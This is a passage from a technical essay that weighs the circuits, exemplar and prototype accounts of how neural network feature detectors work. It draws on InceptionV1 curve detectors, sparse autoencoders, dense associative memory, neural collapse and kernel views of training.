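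Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The images came in equal numbers from each band of response strength. He labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, or curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred angle. The labels separated cleanly by response, with clear curves at the top, imperfect ones below them, and curves at the wrong angle having the most negative totals. Some images he hadn't counted as curves had also activated the unit. Tracing which inputs had contributed often revealed a faint curve he had missed, partly because looking at so many curves had given him afterimages.

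The clean separation makes the unit look more selective than it is in ordinary use. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and strong responses are very rare. When the researchers weighted each response by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the remainder comes from labelling errors, and some is probably the unit misfiring.

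For the rotation test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated a curve detector. Its response faded gradually as the response of the detector for the next angle grew. The whole family therefore responds to the same shape at different angles.

They also drew curves with a program that varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles also produced some response when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder.

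These drawings count against the idea that the unit matches particular photographs. A plain arc has no numerals, hands, shadows or wall behind it, so it shares very little with a photograph of a clock except the curve. A detector that scored the overall resemblance between two pictures would rate the drawing as a poor match, and a very poor one if it used Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

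Defenders of the stored-example view can reply that the network compares the outputs of line and early curve detectors, not pictures, and that a drawn arc may produce outputs very similar to those from the rims of thousands of clocks and plates. But they then give up much of what made their view interesting. If the drawing and the photographs look alike at that stage, it is because earlier detectors have already discarded most of the differences between the photographs.

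### A curve detector without training data

The strongest test was to build the detector by hand. In 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits*, using what they had learned from InceptionV1. One of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the originals, and a small Python program then filled in about 50,000 of them for hundreds of units over five layers. A person can manage this many weights because a pattern that works for one angle also works for the others after rotation. This symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

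The hand-written units combine edges into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curves. They respond to drawn curves with a wide range of radii and angles approximately as the trained units do, but are less robust to changes in colour and texture. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of links between neuroscience and AI, describes the hand-written circuit as reproducing the main findings from the trained one.

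This network was never trained, so its dual form contains only the term for the starting weights. It still detects curves, so a curve detector can work without comparing its input with any past example, even in the loosest sense.

This doesn't prove that the trained detector works in the same way as the hand-written one. Ashby and Rosedahl's model of human categorisation showed that two systems can give the same answers by different means. The evidence here is stronger than a match in behaviour, because researchers can look inside both networks, and the trained one has the same arrangement of positive and negative weights. The difference in robustness is still a reason for some caution, because the trained detector must contain something that the hand-written one lacks, perhaps in the many smaller weights that the simple explanation leaves out.

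### Dog heads and eyes

Dog heads are a harder test because they have several kinds of parts and can face in different directions. InceptionV1 has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, and it uses many units to do so. One of these, 4b:409, responds to photographs of dog heads, but it could in principle be detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur together, arranged roughly as on a head.

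Olah and colleagues traced a related circuit over four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right. At each step, the detectors in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference. Units that respond to a head joined to a neck do so only when the head is on the side that matches their pathway. Finally, the two pathways feed units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The researchers were rather surprised that gradient descent produced this solution, since the network could have ignored direction and responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some direct connections bypass the two pathways, so this description of the circuit is incomplete.

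If the circuits account is right, changing the circuit should have a predictable effect. Olah reported that without the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This confirms that the detector matters, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the circuits account and the exemplar view, because an exemplar model that lost its stored pictures of right-facing animals would probably make the same mistakes.

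As early as the fourth layer, some units combine early curves and a tiny circle detector to detect small circles and simple eyes. That fits the running example, with its dark disc, pale surround and curved edge. But nobody has studied an eye detector nearly as closely as the curve detector 3b:379. Cammarata and his colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. Many other units in the first five layers were inspected for only a few minutes. Most of the evidence for the eye detectors that feed the dog-head circuit comes from generated images, example photographs and a look at the largest weights. Nobody has written an eye or dog-head detector by hand, as was done for curves.

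### What the simple circuits leave out

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Even the well-understood units have many small weights from other features. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the curve circuit to suggest a second cause of strong responses, but they couldn't say what many of the small weights were for.

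*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) makes this point about the car detector. The usual diagram shows connections from windows, wheels and car bodies. The paper asks what justifies choosing those three, and how much of the original unit's response would remain if they were its only connections. It adds that explaining the car detector in terms of wheels leaves open how the previous layer detects wheels. The paper's method automatically removes connections all the way back to the pixels and measures how well the smaller circuit preserves the feature.

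The curve detectors are also fragile. A barely visible change in the angle or curvature of a drawing can shift their response by several standard deviations, and some units are already this sensitive in the second layer. "Detects curves" is a good summary of what 3b:379 does, but we can't use it to predict the response to every picture of a curve.

Polysemantic units, which have several unrelated meanings, are a more basic difficulty. Feature visualisation of the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars produces cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit isn't detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. If one unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately.

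Olah and colleagues found a case where such mixing arises from a clean feature. A detector that responds to windows above wheels is specific to cars, but the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network can represent more features with a limited number of units.

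### Looking past single units

Sparse autoencoders have since given researchers a way to separate these mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features chosen from a much longer list:

activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction across the layer's units, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero.

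*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network's first five layers. The method recovered features that closely match the known curve detectors, and others that fill several of the gaps between them. One double-curve unit split mainly into a detector for each of its two curves, plus a leftover double-curve feature. In autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, so the leftover feature was probably a flaw in the first decomposition. Gorton presents these as selected examples from early work and makes no systematic claim.

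*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features for animal parts in a later layer. For most of these features, units with a five-by-five patch carried roughly half of the feature or a little more. This shows where the features are, but it doesn't trace how simpler features combine to produce them.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the ten units and Gorton's features are all fragments of one larger feature. They used a method that groups directions into blocks, and a single block stayed active for curves at every angle. When a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the activity in this block moves around a closed loop. Each unit responds to only part of the loop, so a researcher who looks at one unit at a time sees a separate detector for each range of angles.

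The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues broke the block's activity into components that repeat once, twice or three times as the curve makes a full turn. These account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in activity, respectively. The component that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version. This explains why some curve-detecting units respond the same way to both, which was an old puzzle.

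This corrects the idea that every feature is a single direction, but the circuits account can accommodate it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah had already argued that the important requirement is that features add together and scale with intensity, and that most circuit work could continue with little change if some features had several dimensions. The position on Fel and colleagues' loop depends on the angle of the curve in the current input. Their results don't identify individual training curves along the loop, although they weren't looking for any.

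The same 2024 update contains a speculation that supports the idea of stored examples better. An autoencoder with 13 million features, trained on Anthropic's language model Claude, found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there, for which the autoencoder had no features. Olah inferred that models contain many rare features that current methods can't resolve, and suggested that some might be "memorization features". If so, the features researchers have examined so far would be a biased sample, because common, general features such as curves are the easiest to find and features close to stored examples would be among the hardest.

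### Circuits in newer models

Much of the circuit work of 2025 and 2026 concerns transformers, including ones that process images. A common tool is the transcoder, which is trained to replace one processing step in the network. It produces nearly the same output as that step, using only a small number of active features. Each feature has one set of numbers that determines when it becomes active and another that determines what it contributes, so researchers can follow connections from one feature to the next.

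*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders to trace how an image model recognises an abstract concept from concrete visual features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does similar work on models that handle both images and text, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests substitutes that span several layers of an image model. All three extend the idea of assembly from simpler features beyond InceptionV1. But such circuits run through a substitute that only approximates the original model, so *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also intervenes on features to check that they have the effects the circuit predicts.

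Superposition also makes the weights harder to read. Suppose a car feature and a dog feature share some units, and a later unit uses the dog feature to recognise terriers. The car feature will then appear to be connected to terriers too. This connection has little effect because cars and dogs rarely occur together, but a researcher reading the weights would see it alongside the meaningful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on one example. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies the same problem in a real but very small model. Some of the confusing connections in transformers are large, so ignoring small weights doesn't remove them.

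One response is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained units for natural concepts, joined by a few connections that a person could understand. Sparser weights made the models less capable, although making the models larger reduced this loss. The experiment shows that a network can perform language tasks with readable circuits, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks already do. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observe that researchers have learned much more about what ordinary networks represent than about how the weights compute it.

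Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature in Claude that responds to eyes in prose, in faces made of typed characters, and in computer code for drawings. An @ sign doesn't activate the feature by itself, but it does after a few typed lines that suggest the top of a head. In drawing code, a small circle activates the feature only after a larger circle has been drawn for the face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes ahead of the code for the face, the feature stopped responding.

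The same @ sign can therefore count as an eye or not, depending on what comes before it. One would expect this if the model combines a small round shape with evidence of a face. But a model that compared the whole drawing with drawings from its training might behave the same way, and Anthropic's researchers hadn't yet investigated how the feature becomes active.

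## The view that detectors match a learned prototype

On the prototype view, a unit's weights are a template of one ideal input, blended from many examples during training. The weighted sum measures how well a new input matches this template. Recognition depends on resemblance, as it does on the exemplar view, but the unit does not store individual examples.

### A template and a store of examples

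Suppose an eye detector trains on three patches, each with one part of the eye hidden. Its inputs for "dark disc", "pale surround" and "curved edge" are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which average to (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). A faint but complete eye could match this average exactly, even though its inputs differ from those of each training patch by a total of 1.33.

The table gives three scores for this faint eye and for two other inputs. The two similarity columns use exp(−3d), where d is the sum of the differences between two patches. The last column is the ordinary weighted sum, with the average as the weights and no bias.

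| Input | Similarity to the average | Total similarity to the three patches | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint whole eye (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 1 | 0.055 | 1.33 |
| First training patch again (1, 1, 0) | 0.018 | 1.005 | 1.33 |
| Strong whole eye (1, 1, 1) | 0.050 | 0.149 | 2 |

A template matcher scores the faint eye about 55 times higher than the training patch, while a store of examples scores the training patch about 18 times higher. The ordinary unit gives both the same score and gives a higher score to the strong eye, which isn't especially close to the average or to any training patch.

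So a unit whose weights are an average isn't automatically a template matcher in the strict sense. It measures how far the input extends in the template's direction. The two measures agree if the network first scales all its inputs to the same length, because the squared distance between an input x and a template w is

|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2w · x

and only the last term then varies from one input to the next. With lengths of 1, the two whole eyes become identical and score 1.15, while the training patch scores 0.94.

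### Dense associative memory

With a model from physics, researchers can adjust how closely a network's units resemble whole templates. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores each memory as a pattern of +1s and −1s, with one value per unit. Given a damaged pattern, the network flips units one at a time whenever a flip lowers the energy, a number that is low when the current pattern resembles a memory. When this works, the network settles on the memory closest to the damaged pattern.

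Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, generalised the energy. For a current pattern s and memories m₁ to m_K, it is

E = −[F(m₁ · s) + F(m₂ · s) + … + F(m_K · s)]

In the version they trained on images, F(z) is zⁿ when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Hopfield's original network corresponds to n = 2 (without the cut-off at zero). A higher n gives more weight to the best match. Suppose one memory has an overlap of 10 with the current pattern and ten others have overlaps of 5. With n = 2 the best match contributes 100 to a total of 350, or 29%. With n = 3 it contributes 44%, and with n = 20 more than 99.99%.

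This sharpening lets the network hold many more memories before they interfere. For a network of 100 units, Krotov and Hopfield's formula for perfect recall allows about 11 random memories when n is 2, about 360 when n is 3 and about 7,240 when n is 4.

They then applied the idea to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each memory had a part for the pixels and a part for the ten labels, and the network filled in the label of a new image in one step. The 2,000 memories started as random numbers rather than training images, and gradient descent adjusted them to reduce classification errors.

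Krotov and Hopfield showed that this one-step memory is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, provided the labels carry much less information than the images. The pixel part of each memory becomes the incoming weights of a hidden unit, and the label part becomes its outgoing weights. The unit's activation function is the derivative of F, so a power of n in the energy becomes a power of n − 1 in the activation function. ReLU is linear for positive inputs, so it corresponds to n = 2.

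The learned memories looked more like whole digits as n rose. At n = 2 and n = 3 they looked like strokes and blotches that could help to recognise several digits. At n = 20 many were recognisable digits, and at n = 30 most were whole digits or large portions of them. At small n, most memories supported three to five different digits. At n = 30, more than 40% supported only one, and for over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributed less than 90% as much to the decision as the strongest one. Accuracy hardly depended on these changes. The error was about 1.6% at n = 2, slightly lower at n = 3 and still competitive around n = 20.

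This counts against the view that ordinary detectors are prototypes, because ReLU networks are at the end of the scale where the hidden units behave like features. However, the experiment used one hidden layer and small pictures of digits, and the exponent isn't the only thing that affects whether units behave like prototypes. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports prototype behaviour in the traditional Hopfield network, where n = 2. Hebbian learning strengthens the connections between units that are active together, whereas Krotov and Hopfield used gradient descent to reduce errors.

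Many researchers use the term "prototype extraction" for this ability to recover a pattern after training only on distorted versions of it. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Hebbian rules on this and other memory tasks, with each training pattern shown only once. The simplest rule, which counts how often pairs of units are active together, had the lowest capacity. Rules derived from Bayesian statistics did best in almost all conditions.

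A memory network can also work without storing whole templates. In *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026) gave each hidden unit a simple threshold, so that many could be active at once. They stored all 60,000 MNIST training images with only 50 hidden units, and the network settled into 57,913 distinct states for them. Each hidden unit held a component shared by many digits, and the network represented each image as a combination of components. Recall was approximate, but the images remained recognisable. A system can therefore keep nearly every example distinguishable while each unit holds only a shared part, which is closer to the circuits account than to either of its rivals.

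### What the learned memories contain

Thériault and Tantari (2025) describe the clearest case of a network that classifies by its nearest template in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*. They trained a dense associative memory with 1,000 memories on MNIST, where it reached 96% accuracy. They then replaced the model with a simpler procedure that finds the memory most similar to the test image and answers with that memory's most likely label. This procedure gave the same answer as the full model for about 98% of test images. The two agreed on about 99% of the images the model classified correctly and 70% of those it got wrong, so several memories probably influence the decision on difficult digits.

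It would be easy to mistake this for exemplar-based comparison. But the memories are learned, and the equations for a fully trained model show what they consist of. Apart from a rescaling to length 1, each memory is

w = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + r₃x₃ + …

where the x's are the training images and each r is the share of that image that the model assigns to this memory. An image that strongly resembles the memory and has a fitting label gets a large share. If one image had nearly all the weight, the memory would be a copy of it. If many similar images had moderate weights, it would be their average. With 1,000 memories for 60,000 images, most memories presumably summarise a group of similar digits, such as sevens with a crossbar.

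That is a compromise between one prototype per category and one node per example. The shares are never negative, so each memory is a true weighted average. By contrast, the dual form has negative as well as positive terms, so an ordinary unit's weights may look nothing like an average of its inputs. The 98% figure comes from a model designed to assign each input to a single cluster, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary networks behave this way.

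### When a network returns the summary and when it returns an example

Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, studied a network that stores every example and can still produce a prototype. He started with hidden patterns that the network never received, made several noisy copies of each, and stored all the copies without labels. The network then received a new noisy copy and computed a weighted average of the stored ones, with weights that grew exponentially with their similarity to the new copy. This is the same calculation as one step of attention in a transformer. A setting called the inverse temperature controlled how steeply the weights grew.

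In one simulation there were 100 hidden patterns of 1,000 pixels, with 16 stored copies of each. About 75% of the pixels in each copy were correct. The outcome depended on the steepness:

- When the weights grew slowly, the 99 irrelevant patterns drowned out the right one.
- At a moderate steepness, the network averaged the copies of the right pattern, so much of their noise cancelled out. At best, about 96% of the output pixels matched the hidden pattern.
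- When the weights grew very steeply, nearly all the weight went to the closest stored copy. The network returned that copy, and the match fell to about 76%.

The stored contents were the same throughout, so whether this network behaves like a prototype model or an exemplar model depends entirely on how it retrieves them. Hintzman proposed something close to this for human memory with MINERVA 2. The useful middle range of steepness was also wider in larger networks, spanning a factor of about four with 250 pixels and about ten with 4,000. Feeding the output back in until it stopped changing usually spoiled the result, because the network drifted from the common pattern to one of the stored copies unless those copies were very good.

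The results were different for real pictures. Alemanno stored 256 examples of each class from MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The best accuracy was 90% on digits and 80% on clothing, at steep settings where only roughly three examples per class had much weight for digits and ten for clothing. Matching against one prototype per class gave only 71% and 62%. Each class of artificial patterns had a single original behind it, but there is no such original for a 7 or a shoe. A small local average works better than a global one because the classes contain subgroups.

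Alemanno also let gradient descent choose the stored items. He gave a network as many adjustable slots as there were training examples and trained it to clean up corrupted examples. For the noisier datasets, the slots ended up almost identical to training examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction). This isn't very surprising, since the easiest way to restore an example is to keep a copy of it. But it shows that gradient descent can learn templates that are copies of individual examples rather than averages, when the network has room for every example and the task rewards exact copies.

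### Neural collapse

The best-known evidence for prototypes in ordinary deep networks concerns the last layer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The loss can still fall at that stage because the network can assign higher probability to the correct labels.

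During this phase, the activity that the last layer receives for each training picture approaches the average for that picture's class. The class averages also spread out until they are equally far from their common centre and separated by equal angles around it, about 96 degrees for ten classes. The weights of each class's output unit then line up with that class's average. As a result, the network assigns each picture to the class whose average is nearest to the picture's activity.

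This layer chooses the class with the nearest average, which follows from the formula for squared distance given earlier. For one input, |x|² is the same for every class. If the class averages all have the same length, |w|² is also the same, so the class with the largest weighted sum has the smallest distance. Unlike in the eye example, the weighted sum therefore works as a true template match in this layer.

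Full neural collapse requires particular conditions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) assumes that each class has the same number of examples and that the number of units in the last hidden layer is at least the number of classes minus one, since the class averages can't spread out evenly in a smaller layer. It also says that standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training long after the error reaches zero, although the trend is visible earlier. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) adds that collapse also depends on the choice of optimiser.

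There are theoretical reasons to expect this collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reviews proofs that the collapsed arrangement minimizes loss in a simplified model with weight decay, where the earlier layers can produce any activity. Other proofs extend this result to some realistic architectures, including transformers. But proving that an arrangement is optimal doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

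Collapse is also much less complete in other layers and on inputs outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding on training pictures but found that it did not hold for test pictures in ResNet18, a standard image network. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites evidence of a weaker form in intermediate layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found a counterpart beyond the last layer in networks that predict quantities rather than classes. However, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspections of deep networks and of a visual area of the brain don't support collapse to one point per class. The disagreement may come partly from how long the networks trained and whether the researchers looked at training pictures or new ones.

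Even complete collapse would support the prototype view less than it seems to. If all the training pictures of a class produce the same last-layer activity, then the class average and every example are at the same point. The nearest average and the nearest example would always belong to the same class, so we couldn't tell from the last layer's choices which comparison it makes. Collapse does remove the differences between examples of a class from the last layer's inputs. But it rules out very little for an eye detector in a middle layer, because the detector's inputs still vary a great deal from one eye to another, and a network trained to name dog breeds has no class label for eyes.

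### Distance from a prototype or strength along a direction

Alan Oursland has argued that a unit measures how far an input is from a prototype, so an output near zero indicates the best match. Most researchers instead take a large output as a sign that a unit has found its feature.

The mathematics behind this view is sound, because a unit can compute how far an input is from the average example of a feature. Suppose that, along some direction in the input, the examples have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. For an input at position p, a unit with weight 0.5 in that direction and a bias of −2.5 computes 0.5p − 2.5 = (p − 5)/2. If the unit then takes the absolute value, its output is the number of standard deviations between the input and the average, which is the Mahalanobis distance along that direction. Two ReLU units with opposite weights and biases give the same result when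 their outputs are added, because each responds to inputs on one side of the average.

The unit ignores all other directions, so an input at position 5 counts as a perfect match however unusual it is in those directions. A single ReLU unit is even less selective, because it outputs zero for everything on one side of its boundary. In the running example, the eye detector gave 0.75 for an eye and 0 for a window frame. On Oursland's reading, the window frame is the match, and the eye gets a higher output because it is far from the things that aren't eyes.

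In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) tested the idea on small networks trained on MNIST, each with one hidden layer that used either ReLU or absolute values. After training, he altered the totals of all the hidden units and measured the effect on accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

| Alteration | ReLU network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 98% accuracy | About 99% accuracy |
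| Multiply the totals by anything from 0.1 to 2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cap outputs at half their maximum or higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Add or subtract a share of each unit's range | Accuracy holds only between −3% and +2% | Accuracy falls below 99% outside ±1% |

Oursland concluded that these networks depend on small distances near the boundary and not on the size of large outputs.

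The multiplication test is weak evidence for this. If all the hidden outputs double, the weighted sums in the next layer double as well, and apart from the effect of the biases, the same digit still gets the highest score. That would happen whether the outputs meant distances or strengths. Oursland considered a related explanation, that the final step of the network cancels out changes of scale. The shift test has a similar problem. A unit that detects a feature by its strength also needs a threshold, so moving the thresholds of every hidden unit would disrupt it too. The test with capped outputs is more informative, because it shows that differences among the largest outputs matter little. But a detector that mainly signals whether something is present should give the same result. Oursland acknowledged that the experiments couldn't rule out the usual reading, partly because nobody has defined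 it precisely enough to test.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 better fit the usual reading, in which a high output means a match. Clean drawings of curves activate them strongly, and one of them, 3b:379, outputs zero most of the time. If zero meant a match, that unit's prototype would include almost everything except curves. The unit could be described that way, but "responds to curves" is much shorter and predicts more.

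Outside researchers don't seem to have published a reply, but Oursland's own follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), gave mixed results. He forced the outputs of small networks to be positive and took the largest output as the answer. The ReLU version scored only 56% on MNIST, but it reached 96% when the smallest output was the answer instead, as the distance reading predicts. Networks using absolute values did better with the largest output (96%) than with the smallest (92%). Oursland also gives a more ordinary explanation for the ReLU failure, which is that nine in ten training digits push any given output unit down, and a third of the units ended up permanently at zero. He concluded that networks can use either kind of representation, though he still thought ReLU networks tended towards distances.

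Oursland later used the distance reading to design a new network. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) describes a single layer whose units compete to be closest to each input. Its learned features looked like digit prototypes. In a small number of trials, a simple classifier using these features reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for features from a standard sparse autoencoder. This shows that the distance reading can help build a prototype network, but not that ordinary training produces one.

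The same paper accepts that a network performs the same operations whether we call its outputs distances or confidences. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) likewise says that the interpretation "motivates the framework rather than carrying the mathematics". The interpretation still affects how researchers study a unit. Feature visualisation searches for the image that gives the unit's largest output, and if that output is a distance, the image is as far from the prototype as the search can get.

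## Whether an exact rewriting shows what the network does

The dual form gives exactly the same output as a trained layer, but a formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. The match therefore doesn't show that the layer compares each new input with its training inputs.

### Several histories for one detector

After training on two patches, the toy detector had weights of (1, 1) and gave the test patch (1, 0.5) a score of 1.5. If it had instead trained on the single patch (1, 1) with an error signal of +1, the weights and score would have been the same, but the dual form would have had only one term. Other training histories would also produce these weights.

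| Training patches and error signals | Final weights | Score of (1, 0.5) in the dual form |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) with +1, then (0, 1) with +1 | (1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| (1, 1) with +1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) with +1, then (1, 0) with −1 | (1, 1) | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| None, because a person set the weights by hand | (1, 1) | 1.5, all from the starting weights |

These four detectors are identical in every respect that could affect their output, and they carry out the same two multiplications on the same numbers. So "compares with past examples" doesn't describe what a detector does when it runs. If it did, one of them would be comparing the test patch with a bare disc and a bare surround, and another with a whole eye, even though their computations are the same. Nobody could work out from the weights which examples a detector was supposed to be using.

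In the digit network that Irie and colleagues trained, the dual form of the second layer's weights has 384,000 entries. That layer connects 800 units to 800 others, so 800 suitably chosen entries would reproduce what it learned exactly, and none would need to come from a digit. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that more compact rewritings exist. They prefer the version with training inputs because it links predictions to data, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence that the layer compares inputs with past examples.

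Nobody disputes that past examples shaped the weights. A defender of the exemplar view could argue that such history sometimes belongs in a description. For example, a footprint is the print of one particular boot, even if another boot would have left the same mark. That seems fair, but it only supports the claim about how the weights were formed.

### Other differences from a comparison

The two forms also require different amounts of computation. In the same layer, the ordinary calculation takes 640,000 multiplications per picture. The dual form compares the picture with 384,000 entries and combines their error signals, which takes about 614 million. Training for twice as long would double the dual form's figure without changing the ordinary one. Irie and colleagues define two systems as equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input, however much computation each requires. Engineers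 do care about the amount of computation, and some use the same equality in reverse, to replace a language model's growing list of stored items with a table of fixed size.

Above the first layer, the stored entries were also recorded when the network was only partly trained. Suppose that early in training unit 1 responded to dark discs and unit 2 to pale surrounds, and that by the end they had swapped roles. A training picture of a bare disc was stored as (1, 0). The same picture now produces (0, 1), so its similarity to its own entry is zero. A complete swap is unlikely, but some drift in what units respond to is normal because all the layers train at once.

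Even without drift, the dot product is an odd measure of similarity. The patch (1, 0.5) scores 1.25 against itself and 1.5 against (1, 1), so it counts as more similar to a different patch than to itself. Doubling its values also doubles its similarity to every other patch. In Nosofsky's formula, similarity never exceeds 1 and reaches it only for identical items. His formula also counts every stored eye towards "eye", whereas in the dual form even a training eye can have a negative error signal. Negative error signals alone don't rule out an exemplar model, since the association weights in ALCOVE can be negative. But the dual form's sum differs from the one that made exemplar theory successful in psychology.

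### Marr's levels

One could reply that an algorithmic claim only has to specify which inputs lead to which outputs. The dual form would then fully meet that requirement, and computation and storage would be only implementation details.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to sort out such disputes in his 1982 book *Vision*, which distinguishes three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, two shop tills might each charge for five coffees at £3, one by adding 3 five times and the other by multiplying 3 by 5. Both get £15, so they match at the computational level, but they use different algorithms, and only the till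 that adds takes longer as the order grows.

Under Marr's scheme, the reply fails because equal outputs establish a match only at the computational level. The dual form calculates a similarity score for every training input, which an ordinary network never does.

A match at the computational level can still reveal a limit on what a detector can learn. Irie and colleagues point out that if a new input has a similarity of zero to every training input, training contributes nothing to the layer's response. Suppose the toy detector had a third input, for eyelashes, that was zero in every training patch. The weight on eyelashes would stay at its starting value, which the dual form makes obvious. In a large network, though, the training inputs probably cover nearly every direction, so the limit rules out very little.

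### What Domingos's theorem leaves open

Domingos's formula for a whole network uses a more flexible similarity than the dot product, so it might survive some of these objections. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) find the formula hard to interpret because its coefficients depend on the new input. They suggest stopping one step earlier in the proof, where the *change* in the network's output at each instant of training is exactly a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its current similarity to the new input, and this contribution can be negative.

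They then tested whether networks only interpolate between known examples, as Domingos suggested, or can learn a method that works for every input. In one test, a small network received a row of 64 positions with two of them marked, and had to determine whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. It trained on 1,024 examples and answered correctly for all 2,016 possible rows. Comparing raw inputs to find the most similar training row wouldn't have been enough, because rows equally distant from a given row can have different answers.

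A harder task was to fill in everything between pairs of marks. A simple method is to go along the row and switch between "outside" and "inside" at each mark. Courtois and colleagues designed a network that could carry out this method, and with enough units it learned to. After training on rows with 10 marks, it handled rows with 20 almost perfectly. When they made one of its filters slightly larger, it no longer learned the method.

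They also used 10,000 pictures to train a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture and then expands it again, to fill in outlines of two-dimensional shapes. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on new shapes of the same kind, but by only 51% on a much more convoluted shape.

Courtois and colleagues conclude that Domingos was right and that a network "only learns based on similarity", but their experiments don't really support this. Domingos's formula fits the small network, which got every row right, at least as well as it fits the U-Net, which was trained with a more complicated optimiser that their version of the theorem doesn't cover. If the output is a sum over training examples whether or not a network finds a general method, the theorem can't explain why the U-Net failed. A network that had assembled a half-right rule from simple features would probably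 also fail on convoluted shapes.

They also point out that Domingos measures the similarity of two pictures by comparing their gradients, which include the activity of the last hidden layer if the network's last layer is linear. The network uses only this activity to produce its output, so if it classifies its training pictures perfectly, the gradients separate the classes perfectly too. The kernel can separate eyes from keyholes because the network has already learned the difference, so it only seems to explain how the network distinguishes them.

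### Fixed and learned similarity

How much this matters depends on how much the kernel changes during training. In one theoretical limit, it doesn't change at all. As layers become very wide and each unit's share of the learning shrinks accordingly, individual weights barely move. The gradients then stay as they were at the start, and the trained network is exactly a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. The blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) calls this the "lazy" end of a scale, with networks whose hidden layers change substantially at the "rich" end. The post argues that networks are kernel machines all along the scale, but that the kernel evolves everywhere except at the lazy end.

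In the lazy regime, hidden units respond almost as they did when their weights were random, and the network improves through tiny changes that add up only at the output. No hidden unit becomes an eye detector unless it happened to start as one. The cleanest form of the kernel argument therefore applies to networks that don't develop the feature detectors it was supposed to explain.

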